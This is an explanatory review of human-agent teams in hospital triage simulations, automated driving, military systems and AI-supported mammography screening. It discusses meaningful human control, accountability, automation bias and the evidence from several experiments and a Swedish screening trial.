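# Human-agent teams in healthcare, autonomous driving and defence: who holds control and who answers for the outcome

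## What human-agent teams are, and what it means to control one

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems, called agents, that divide the work on a shared task. An agent may advise, decide or act. A doctor who reads an agent's recommendation before giving a patient the last intensive-care bed works in such a team. So do a driver who watches the road while software steers and a naval officer whose screen shows ships that software has sorted into friendly and hostile.

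All three have a morally sensitive task, meaning one whose decisions can wrong or seriously harm someone and are subject to ethical norms, law or both. The harm need not be immediate. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out that a system that only labels ships may lead someone further down the chain of command to open fire. They also count decisions to hold back or to leave the matter to someone else as moral decisions.

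Researchers disagree about when a tool counts as a teammate. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by features that psychologists use to describe human teams, such as who leads and how much the members depend on one another, and found five quite different types of team under the same name. Some of the researchers they cite reserve the word "team" for groups that people form on purpose and that last for more than one interaction, which would probably exclude a car that brakes by itself. A broader definition is more useful for questions of control and blame, because a patient harmed by bad advice has the same complaint whether it came from a teammate or a tool.

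### Control, the feeling of control, accountability and liability

People who say that a human was "in control" of an agent may mean any of four things. Practical control means having all the information, time, skill and authority needed to change the outcome. The feeling of control is only the belief that one has practical control. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the legal duty to pay damages or face punishment for a harm.

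An invented case shows how far they can diverge. A hospital uses an agent to rank patients waiting for an intensive-care bed. Anna, the night doctor, approves each ranking. She has less than a minute for each, and her screen doesn't show how old the blood results behind it are. Nothing happens without her approval, and she feels in control. Ben, who runs the hospital's software, set the agent months ago to treat a patient's latest blood result as current, however old it was. He knew what the setting did, had weeks to reconsider it, and could have changed it in an afternoon. One night a patient whose last test is eight hours old gets worse, stays low on the list and dies on a general ward. Carla, the head of intensive care, has to explain the death to the family and then to an inquiry, and she loses her post over it. The hospital, which counts as a person in law, pays the damages.

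So Ben had practical control, Anna felt in control, Carla was accountable and the hospital was liable. This division is legally ordinary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A hospital can therefore owe money for a death even if no court could fairly convict anyone of causing it. Holding Carla accountable is harder to defend. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that people's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system, and Carla had the authority but did not know the setting existed.

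### Three ways to divide the work

How much practical control a person has depends largely on how the team splits the task. Three designs cover most cases. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO described a version of each in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) and tried them with health professionals in a simulated pandemic.

In the advisory design, the agent recommends and the human decides every case. The agent has usually learned from other people's earlier decisions, and it needs no model of moral values because it never decides anything. The human has to judge each case well enough to withstand bad advice, and has to do so in time. The design does little to help her decide in time, because she still decides every case and now also has the agent's explanations to read, which people in a hurry may skip. Automation bias is the tendency to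 follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that wrong advice in an advisory design can sway people without their noticing.

The divided design leaves some cases to the human and some to the agent, and in the TNO version the agent sorts them. It handles routine patients itself and passes on any case it classifies as a moral dilemma, such as two patients who both need the one free bed. To do this, it needs a model of human values good enough to recognise a dilemma, though not to resolve one. The human can overrule the sorting at any time, but to do so she must review the cases the agent has kept while also deciding the hard ones, so she may never see a dilemma that the agent has misclassified as routine.

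Passing a case to a human can also shift the blame to them. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that returns control to its driver without warning in difficult motorway traffic. The driver has too little time and understanding of the situation to do anything useful. If the car then crashes, the driver becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little power to prevent it.

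In the pre-instructed design, the human gives the agent instructions beforehand and the agent then decides alone. Teams choose it when events move too fast for people, as in missile defence, or when communications are unreliable, as in a search for survivors underground. The human therefore does most of the work before the event, through what van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. Someone who gives instructions a week ahead has time to think but has to guess at the circumstances. By the time the problem arises and the circumstances can be known, there may be no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise settling as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late corrections.

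It isn't always clear whether an agent is only carrying out a decision that a human has already made. A guided torpedo is, since its crew chose the target at launch. Humans leave more of the decision to a naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain ship's acoustic signature, and much more to an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues find no sharp line between such cases, and rely on expert judgment of whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

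Current agents plan and carry out long series of actions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the instructions for such agents should state the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the values that bear on cases the rules don't settle, and when the agent must hand back to a human. Even good instructions need revision. In their running example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and turns down meetings on her behalf, each time for a sound reason. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, whom she has a duty to supervise. Checking each decision separately would have found nothing wrong, so she has to read back through the agent's record, notice the pattern and rewrite the instructions.

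None of the designs guarantees that the human has meaningful control. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) argue that control is meaningful only when people have enough mental capacity to exercise it and the system behaves predictably enough in the setting where they use it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The campaign organisation Article 36 popularised it as a demand that humans, not computers, remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" is there because a human can easily be "in the loop" while controlling very little, as when a soldier presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

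The demand won wide support before anybody had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supplied one in 2018. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account from individuals to systems of people and machines, and derived two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

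Tracking requires the system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. A system meets this requirement if its behaviour would have changed to match different relevant facts or reasons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity. A system can do well for a long time while tracking the wrong thing. One image classifier was very successful at separating wolves from huskies, but it turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

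Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be able to recognise that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their role.

Anna's hospital fails on tracking, at least for patients with old blood tests. The reason that matters is that the bed should go to whoever needs it most. But the agent's ranking didn't respond to the patient's growing need. It ranked him low while he was getting worse, just as it would have if he had been stable all night.

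Arguably, the agent tracked Ben's reasons perfectly well if all he wanted was a ranking with no gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count. They accept the awkward result that a commander has a weapon under meaningful human control even when he knows it cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The attack is a crime, and the commander is clearly responsible for it. Control in this sense is a condition for a system to be acceptable, but it doesn't make the system good.

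Tracing fails at the hospital in a less obvious way. Ben understands the setting but assumes that the doctors check every ranking and would be responsible for a death. Anna knows that she would be held responsible for a death but believes the blood results are fresh. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but neither has all of it alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overrate the weapon. They see a responsibility gap there, which is a harm caused by an agent for which no person can fairly be held responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines the gap as a situation "in which no moral agent is responsible".

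Ben's case may not be a true gap. If a moment's thought would have told him that the family might blame him, he was "in a position to understand", and his failure was ordinary carelessness. Baum and colleagues avoid this question where a human has instructed an agent in advance. They hold that whoever set the instructions must answer for what follows, whether or not they were at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Ben would then owe the family an explanation either way. That seems right, but the family may want damages or a punishment, which a duty to explain does not provide.

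### Whether anyone can test for it

NATO research groups developed a less philosophical account of control. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reports their working description, in which people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. It rests on six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. This comes close to practical control. Anna would score badly on time and on understanding of the system, while Ben would score well on both. Unlike tracing, the NATO description doesn't require anyone to realise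 that they will have to answer for the outcome.

Critics consider all such formulas too vague. Boardman and McNeish report that some states at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have objected that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous for law or policy and has no unifying theory behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues record the complaint that it gives designers no concrete guidance. The objection is serious because a requirement that nobody can test is easy to satisfy on paper. At the talks, the result is called "nominal human control", in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy and can do little or nothing about what happens.

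The best reply is to build a test for a particular task rather than a general one. For tracking, that means listing the people whose reasons count and what those reasons are. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes a scheme that starts with moral reasons (respecting regulations), moves to strategic ones (going home) and tactical ones (overtaking), and ends with the steering itself. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should make one that the driver finds smooth. *CARE Drive* (2026), a framework for evaluating whether AI driving models respond to reasons, builds on earlier work that used such lists of people and reasons in formal decision procedures.

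George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured what drivers did and felt. They put 24 people in a simulator on a two-lane country road, where the car steered itself past slower traffic. In every automated run the car also steered, without warning, towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent the crash. In one mode the driver and the software both applied force to the steering wheel continuously. In the other the driver took over completely by pushing hard enough. After each run the drivers rated whether they had had sufficient control. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

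Perhaps drivers who felt at ease with the car took longer to notice its mistake, but that is a guess. The participants were young people from one university community, and George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as a general claim about drivers. Even so, the finding is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on asking people how much control they had. Van der Waa and colleagues treat the experience of control as one of three measurable parts of meaningful human control, along with the team's compliance with ethical guidelines and with the human's own moral values. Anna's hospital would have learned very little from a high score for the experience of control.

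Investigators of a real crash or death seldom have questionnaire responses, so they have to work from logs, testimony and court files. Four questions help to sort this evidence. What did the team decide? How had it divided the work? Who actually had the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome? Who answered for the outcome?

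## Hospital triage in a simulated pandemic

In the winter of 2020 to 2021, many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of intensive-care beds. The government had a protocol ready, which journalists called "code black", that would have required doctors to choose between patients partly on non-medical grounds. Code black never came into force, but researchers at TNO built a computer simulation of it in which a person and an agent share the choices.

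*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which the player is the doctor on duty in an emergency unit. The hospital has three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and it can send any number of patients home for treatment by a general practitioner. Sixteen patients arrive in each round, at an irregular pace, and the player doesn't know how many are still to come. Each patient has a card with a photo of an invented face, a short history, and the patient's symptom severity, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Patients get sicker while they wait, and some may die before the player reaches them.

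The player has to follow a simplified version of the Dutch protocol, which aims to benefit as many people as possible. For example, a care worker who caught the virus on duty has priority over a similar patient with another job. But the guidelines assign care patient by patient, and the experiment included more severely ill patients than its three beds could hold. Once those beds are full, the guidelines still require intensive care for the next patient who is severely ill but otherwise fit, so any decision the player makes breaks them. Sending a moderately ill patient to intensive care can also break them, because someone else may need the bed more an hour later.

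### Seven professionals and the explanations they didn't read

In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues tried the simulation with seven people who had experience in healthcare. Three worked in hospitals and four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross. Each spent about two hours with an experimenter, thinking aloud while playing. They rated the scenario's realism at 76 out of 100 on average, although two found the pace too high. All seven played a round alone, then worked through the advisory, divided and pre-instructed designs in that order, except for one who missed the divided design because of a technical fault. Because the order was fixed, practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences between designs.

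The agents could give three kinds of explanation. A confidence explanation gives the share of similar past cases in which the agent was right. A feature attribution lists the patient characteristics that counted for or against a decision. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one decision over another. In the advisory design, it appeared when the professional was about to go against the agent's advice. All three were meant to help people judge when to rely on the agent and when to overrule it.

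All seven professionals called the agent's explanations useful afterwards, but they seldom used them during the simulation. "All that text took too much time to read," one said of the advisory design. Another said that reading one explanation in the pre-instructed design meant missing three other patients. Two people in the divided design left patients with the agent without looking at its explanations.

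Time pressure was only part of the reason. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals took this as a sign that they should change their minds. They thought the advice reflected the views of other doctors, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". Another said he ignored the explanations altogether because he believed the same thing. The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, who had looked at the same patients without any limit on beds. Explanations are supposed to correct this kind of misplaced trust, but people who already trust an agent have little reason to open them.

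In a related experiment, reported in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) gave some participants in a simulated pandemic sound advice and others biased advice. The results, which they call exploratory, suggest that people may not have enough control to correct the bias. This complicates regulation. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), the EU's AI Act classes AI for emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, and a doctor who approves biased advice in good faith may appear to provide that oversight.

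Perhaps the agent should provide information without recommending a decision. Five of the professionals in the TNO study wished they still had the advisory design's survival statistics when they moved on to the divided design, so they evidently had time to use them. *Just Following AI Orders*, an experiment on calls about mental health crises, supports the idea. Clinicians and lay people had to choose between sending medical help and the police. When a biased algorithm recommended which to send, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When it only attached a descriptive flag to the case, they kept to their own unbiased judgment.

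Numbers can affect people's judgement too, though. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna estimated the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients from real hospital records. They then saw a computer's estimate and could revise their own. The median shift was about a third of the way towards the computer's estimate, even though the physicians rated their trust in the software at only 4 out of 10. They didn't change their estimate at all in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the computer's.

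For about half of the estimates, chosen at random, the Vienna physicians also saw an explanation. It did not significantly change how far they moved toward the estimate (31% of the distance with an explanation, 35% without). The explanation mixed real and fictional factors and gave them random weights, so a physician who studied it closely had grounds to trust the estimate less. Yet when Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians months later, they remembered trusting the system more when it came with explanations (7 out of 10, against 4 without). An explanation can apparently increase trust even if nobody checks whether it makes sense.

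### Control that takes effect later

In the pre-instructed design, the professionals had control only before the round, when they answered four questions about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. The agent then scored each patient, giving three points for severe symptoms, two for average and one for mild. Each answer added or subtracted a quarter of a point. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 but less than 2.5 went to the ward.

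These answers could cause a severely ill patient to lose her place in intensive care. If her age, job, gender and family situation all counted against her, she would drop from three points to two. Yet none of the professionals experienced the questionnaire as a way of exercising control, not even those who noticed that the agent was following their values. They also felt less responsible for the patients than in the other designs, although the researchers had told them they were responsible for what the agent did.

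Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when they quickly see the effects of what they do. A player who moves a patient to a bed sees it happen, but one who answered a question about family situation some time ago can hardly tell which patient ended up on the ward because of it. They suggest that an agent could simulate the consequences of an instruction before the human commits to it. Ben, in the invented hospital, might have changed his setting if he had watched a simulated night in which a patient with an eight-hour-old blood test got worse.

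However, the study can't separate the effect of the delay from a simpler problem, which is that the pre-instructed design gave the professionals no way to overrule the agent. All seven complained about this. Six ranked the design last, and the seventh liked it best, but only on condition that the human could step in. The missing veto may therefore have bothered them more than the delay did.

Everyone who tried the divided design liked having a veto, which let them take patients back from the agent, and said it added to their sense of control. But most of them struggled to keep an overview because the agent was filling beds from the same small supply. A player could be weighing two patients for the last intensive-care bed while the agent gave it to a third. Players had the authority to prevent this but often lacked the time and information that practical control also requires.

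### Three measures of control

The second experiment took place in February 2021, at the height of the public argument about code black. Van den Bosch and colleagues recruited 21 people with an average age of 27, excluding anyone who worked in or studied medicine. Each participant played a baseline round alone, then one round with each of the three designs in random order. The divided design had changed slightly, so that the participant now handed patients to the agent, which referred them back if the right kind of bed had run out or if several patients had nearly the same score.

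The researchers split meaningful human control into three parts. Subjective control is the experience of being in control, which they measured with a questionnaire on factors such as time pressure and overview, and by replaying four decisions and asking participants how content they were with them. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow the rules of an outside authority. They measured it as the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines, as judged by someone with more than 20 years' experience as an ambulance nurse. Moral control is the ability to make the team act on one's own values. The researchers tried to measure it by comparing the decisions with the views participants had given earlier on age, gender, marital status and profession.

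Only 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest with the divided design, followed by the advisory design. It was lowest among people working alone, though not significantly lower than with the pre-instructed agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain the pattern by who had the final word, since compliance was highest where the human kept it, either directly or by choosing what to hand over. This can't fully explain the results, because the people working alone had the final word on every patient.

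Practice may account for part of it, since everyone played the solo round first and was more experienced by the time they worked with an agent. That experience couldn't help in the pre-instructed design, because they decided nothing. But practice can't explain why the divided design beat the advisory one, because the order of those rounds was random.

Survival followed a similar pattern, with fewer patients dying under the advisory and divided designs than under either people working alone or the pre-instructed agent. But the researchers calculated deaths with a formula they wrote to give players plausible feedback, and they claim no medical validity for it. The result supports only the claim that, under this formula, decisions shared by a person and an agent did better than those either made alone.

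Moral load, meaning the effort and discomfort of making moral choices, was lower in the pre-instructed design than in any other condition. Participants also liked that design least and found it the least believable. The lower load partly reflects how it was measured. One question was whether participants had to make choices they would have been reluctant to make in real life, and someone who makes no choices will naturally say no. Still, the result fits with the professionals' reports of feeling less responsible. Hospital doctors with a lower moral load may feel less distress, but they may also watch the agent less closely.

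Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the conditions, and neither did their contentment with the decisions, although Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their abstract that participants in the advisory and divided designs "felt more engaged, were able to exercise more control". The evidence for more control comes from compliance with the guidelines, and the evidence for engagement comes from how much people liked the task and from remarks to the experimenter. Only 19 people gave ratings, so the test could have missed a real difference and doesn't show that the designs felt equally controllable.

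The questionnaire had other weaknesses. One item asked whether the participant's decisions had led to a good distribution of care, and a participant could agree with that while feeling that the agent had controlled everything. Participants also reported a fairly good overview and not too much time pressure, but many told the experimenter they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

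The measure of moral control scored each decision from −1 (against the participant's values) to +1 (in line with them). Average scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.12 and did not differ significantly from zero or between conditions. The average was −0.14 even in the pre-instructed design, where the researchers had programmed the participant's own stated values into the agent, so these scores do not show that people set their values aside.

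An example the researchers use to explain the agent's scoring suggests what went wrong. A participant wants to favour older people, women, married people and care workers. Two patients, a single male librarian of 28 and a married female nurse of 62, arrive with moderate symptoms and low fitness. In this version of the scoring, a patient needs at least 2 points for a ward bed. The librarian gets 1.2 and goes home, while the nurse gets 2.6 and goes to the ward. If the agent had ignored her social characteristics, she would have got 1.9 and gone home too, so the participant's values got her the bed. But the measure counted a favoured patient as evidence of moral control only if she went to intensive care. It treated a ward bed as unrelated to the participant's values, so it would have recorded this decision as a zero.

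Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their abstract questions about values, which they say didn't make anyone think hard. Other research also suggests that the method was at fault. In *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024) gave hypothetical COVID-19 triage scenarios to 2,296 lay people, who openly discriminated between patients.

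### Holding back a bed

Compliance and survival are hard to interpret unless we know what a good decision would have been, and in this simulation that can depend on patients who haven't arrived yet. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that one intensive-care bed is left when Dora arrives, severely ill but otherwise fit. She has a 95% chance of surviving in intensive care and an 80% chance on the ward. The guidelines would give her the bed. But there is a 50% chance that Erik will arrive within the hour, and he would have a 70% chance of surviving in intensive care and only a 10% chance on the ward.

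If the doctor gives Dora the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.95 plus half of 0.10, or 1.00. If the doctor holds it back, the expected number is 0.80 plus half of 0.70, or 1.15. Holding the bed back lowers Dora's chance of survival by 15 percentage points and raises Erik's by 60 if he comes, so it saves more lives on average whenever the chance of his coming is above one in four.

That doesn't settle whether it is right. Dora is already there, and she would bear a real risk for someone who may never arrive. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, a study of pandemic exercises in Washington State, reports that clinicians were reluctant to stop thinking about the individual patient even though their task was to allocate care fairly across a population. Some found the task at odds with their professional values. The TNO participants had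 clearer instructions, which were to look beyond the individual and benefit the whole group.

The compliance score couldn't reward a doctor for holding a bed back for a later patient, because the ambulance nurse judged each patient's card separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If intensive care is the right answer for both Dora and Erik but only one bed is left, one decision is compliant and the other is a violation, whoever gets the bed. If Erik never comes, holding the bed back just adds a violation.

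Van den Bosch and colleagues write that many participants looked ahead in this way, and that relaxing the guidelines for single patients gave them higher compliance for the group as a whole. The higher compliance is doubtful because, as Dora's case shows, saving a bed mostly moves the violation from one patient to another. The researchers also acknowledge in their limitations that their design can't establish whether participants used the strategy or whether it worked. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well people decided. Some violations were forced, and others may have been the best decisions of the round.

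Whether anyone could have held the bed for Erik depends on the design. In the advisory design the doctor could have, though she might have had to resist advice from people who had never had to think about running out of beds. In the divided design she could have if she kept Dora for herself and the agent didn't fill the bed first. In the pre-instructed design nobody could have. The agent gave a free bed to any patient whose score was high enough, and participants could use the questionnaire to give instructions about marital status but not about keeping a bed in reserve for the next patient.

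### Letting the agent choose which decisions to pass on

The 2021 version of the divided design relied on the agent to recognise a moral dilemma and pass it to the human. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) examined that step more closely with 72 participants in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. In a simulated fire, a robot searched a burning 14-office building for victims while participants supervised it through a chat window. The four kinds of decision included whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send in human firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

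To decide who should decide, the robot estimated how morally sensitive each situation was on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers chose the relevant features with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and had 54 people rate a range of situations. They then fitted a formula for each kind of decision. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim it was

M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·T − 0.48·D

where M is the moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise they are 0.

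Participants worked with two versions of the robot. One passed every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5 to the human, and the other passed on only those above 5. Suppose the building is too hot, the victim is far from the source of the fire, and the decision is whether to send people in. With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47, so the first robot passes the decision to the human and the second makes it alone. With 20 minutes left, the sensitivity is 5.47, so both pass the decision on. Participants could take back any decision or hand one to the robot.

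Overall, the first robot left 71% of decisions to the human and the second only 19%. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between them, and 58% of those preferred the robot that asked more often. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, but only 22 of the 72 participants expressed that preference. Participants' behaviour and ratings support the conclusion better, since they overrode the more autonomous robot more often and trusted its morality less.

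Still, they rarely overrode it. In the survey behind the formulas, people on average became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once the sensitivity passed 4.2. The researchers therefore judged that the human ought to take back any decision rated between 4.2 and the second robot's limit of 5. Participants took back only 27% of these decisions. The cut-off is debatable, as the researchers admit, but the result is consistent with the trouble the TNO professionals had with their veto. If the agent does the sorting, a right to overrule it protects only against the mistakes that people notice in time.

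Explanations had some effect this time. One group of participants saw only the robot's estimate of the sensitivity. A second group also saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took back more decisions than the others, especially sensitive ones when working with the more autonomous robot, though the overall effect was small. Showing the explanation as a picture with each allocation may have helped, since the professionals in the TNO study had to stop and read text. The content probably mattered too, because the picture of feature contributions looked much the same and didn't have this effect. A supervisor who learns that smoke speed added half a point to a score still has to work out what might happen to the victim.

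Verhagen and colleagues also scored meaningful human control using five measures: felt control, knowledge of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions and a sense of moral responsibility. Each participant's score was the lowest of the five, on the principle that control is only as strong as its weakest part. Participants averaged 51 out of 100 with the robot that asked for decisions more often and 47 with the other, a small but significant difference. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the score. The lowest measure was most often the participant's understanding of the robot, which more frequent requests for a decision wouldn't necessarily improve.

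### From the simulation to a hospital

None of these experiments can show which design a hospital should buy. The TNO experiments used either seven professionals or 21 people without medical training. Nearly all of the firefighting participants were under 35 and came from the researchers' university or personal contacts. They worked alone, whereas the Washington exercises had teams that deliberated together. The TNO agents ran on a few lines of arithmetic, so the pre-instructed design may have performed poorly more because the agent was crude than because a human was absent. An agent that took account of patients still to come might do much better.

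Some participants found the choices oppressive, but none had to answer for a death to a family, inquiry or court. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Real doctors might check an agent more carefully because their licence is at stake, or follow it more readily because going against it would be harder to defend if the patient died.

Small simulations can show that a safeguard may fail even in favourable conditions. The seven professionals knew that they were responsible, had an experimenter beside them and had only triage to do. Many still gave up their own opinion when the agent disagreed, and did not read its explanations. A hospital with a busier night shift shouldn't assume that a doctor's approval will catch bad advice. It could test this before the agent goes live by running a simulation with its own staff at their usual pace, including some advice known to be wrong and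 counting how often anyone corrects it.

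## Reading mammograms with AI in breast cancer screening

Unlike the simulated hospitals, breast cancer screening shows how well a human-agent team serves real patients. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists worked with an agent to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from more than 50,000 women. Over the next two years, researchers counted the cancers that the team had missed.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, with a consensus meeting for difficult cases. The programme then either recalls the woman for more tests or gives her the all-clear until the next round. A false positive, meaning a recall that finds no cancer, puts a healthy woman through some anxious weeks and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer keeps growing. The second reader is meant to catch what the first overlooked, but double reading takes a great deal of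 specialist time, nearly all of it spent on normal images. In the Swedish trial, double reading found cancer in about one woman in 200.

### How a score divides the work

The trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The women learned about the trial from their invitation letters, and only 172 opted out.

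In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists turned these marks on only at the end of their own reading. They had instructions to recall any woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

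The agent did not decide whom to recall, but its score determined how much human attention each woman got. Only 7.2% of the mammograms scored 10, which required two readers. The score also affected how the radiologists read the mammograms, because they could see it from the start. Hernström and colleagues showed it to them deliberately, to create what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who sees a 2 expects a healthy breast and should raise fewer false alarms, while one who sees a 10 should search harder. The danger is that a cancer in a mammogram that scores 2 could be missed, because the mammogram has no marks and only one reader, who has reason to expect nothing.

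This arrangement is advisory for the radiologist but pre-instructed for the programme, because the programme chose the cut-off in advance. A radiologist who was unsure about a mammogram with a score of 4 could refer it to a consensus meeting, but a second reader is most useful when the first is sure of their reading.

Whoever chooses the cut-off is in much the same position as Ben, who set the software in the invented hospital, but the manufacturer can unintentionally change the cut-off's effect by updating the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of such software on past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A programme that installed the update would therefore send more cancers to two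 readers even if its rule stayed the same. That is an improvement, but the next update might send fewer. With both versions, only about 45% of the cancers that came to light between screenings had scored 10, so under MASAI's rule most of them would have had a single reader.

### What the trial found

The AI-supported teams found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), and the pairs of radiologists found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI. False positives were almost the same (772 with AI against 765 without), and the AI-supported teams did 44% fewer readings.

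Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman who has one may undergo unnecessary surgery. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in the least aggressive of the cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones. This is reassuring, although the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade (100 against 67).

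A stronger test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next one due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts, 82 and 93, and describes them as "Fewer missed cancer cases".

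That claim is stronger than the evidence. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The result is still important because the programme had given up nearly half of its readings.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (338 plus the 82 interval cancers), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 of 355, or 73.8%, without it. But finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the extra cancers are harmless. If all 76 extra cancers found with AI had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. The next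 screening round should be more informative, because if AI did lead to earlier detection, fewer cancers should remain to be found in the women screened with it.

MASAI's radiologists did not always follow the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Most had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and eleven of the sixteen read over 5,000 a year. A programme with less experienced staff or different software might get different results.

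### When the agent is wrong

A trial of a whole screening programme shows the net effect of using AI, but to see what happens when the AI is wrong, researchers have to introduce mistakes deliberately. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, before most of the current software was in use. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for all ten practice images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

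| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right, but even radiologists with an average of more than 15 years in the job chose the right category less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. The figures probably exaggerate the harm to patients, since a radiologist could pick the wrong category and still decide correctly whether to recall the patient.

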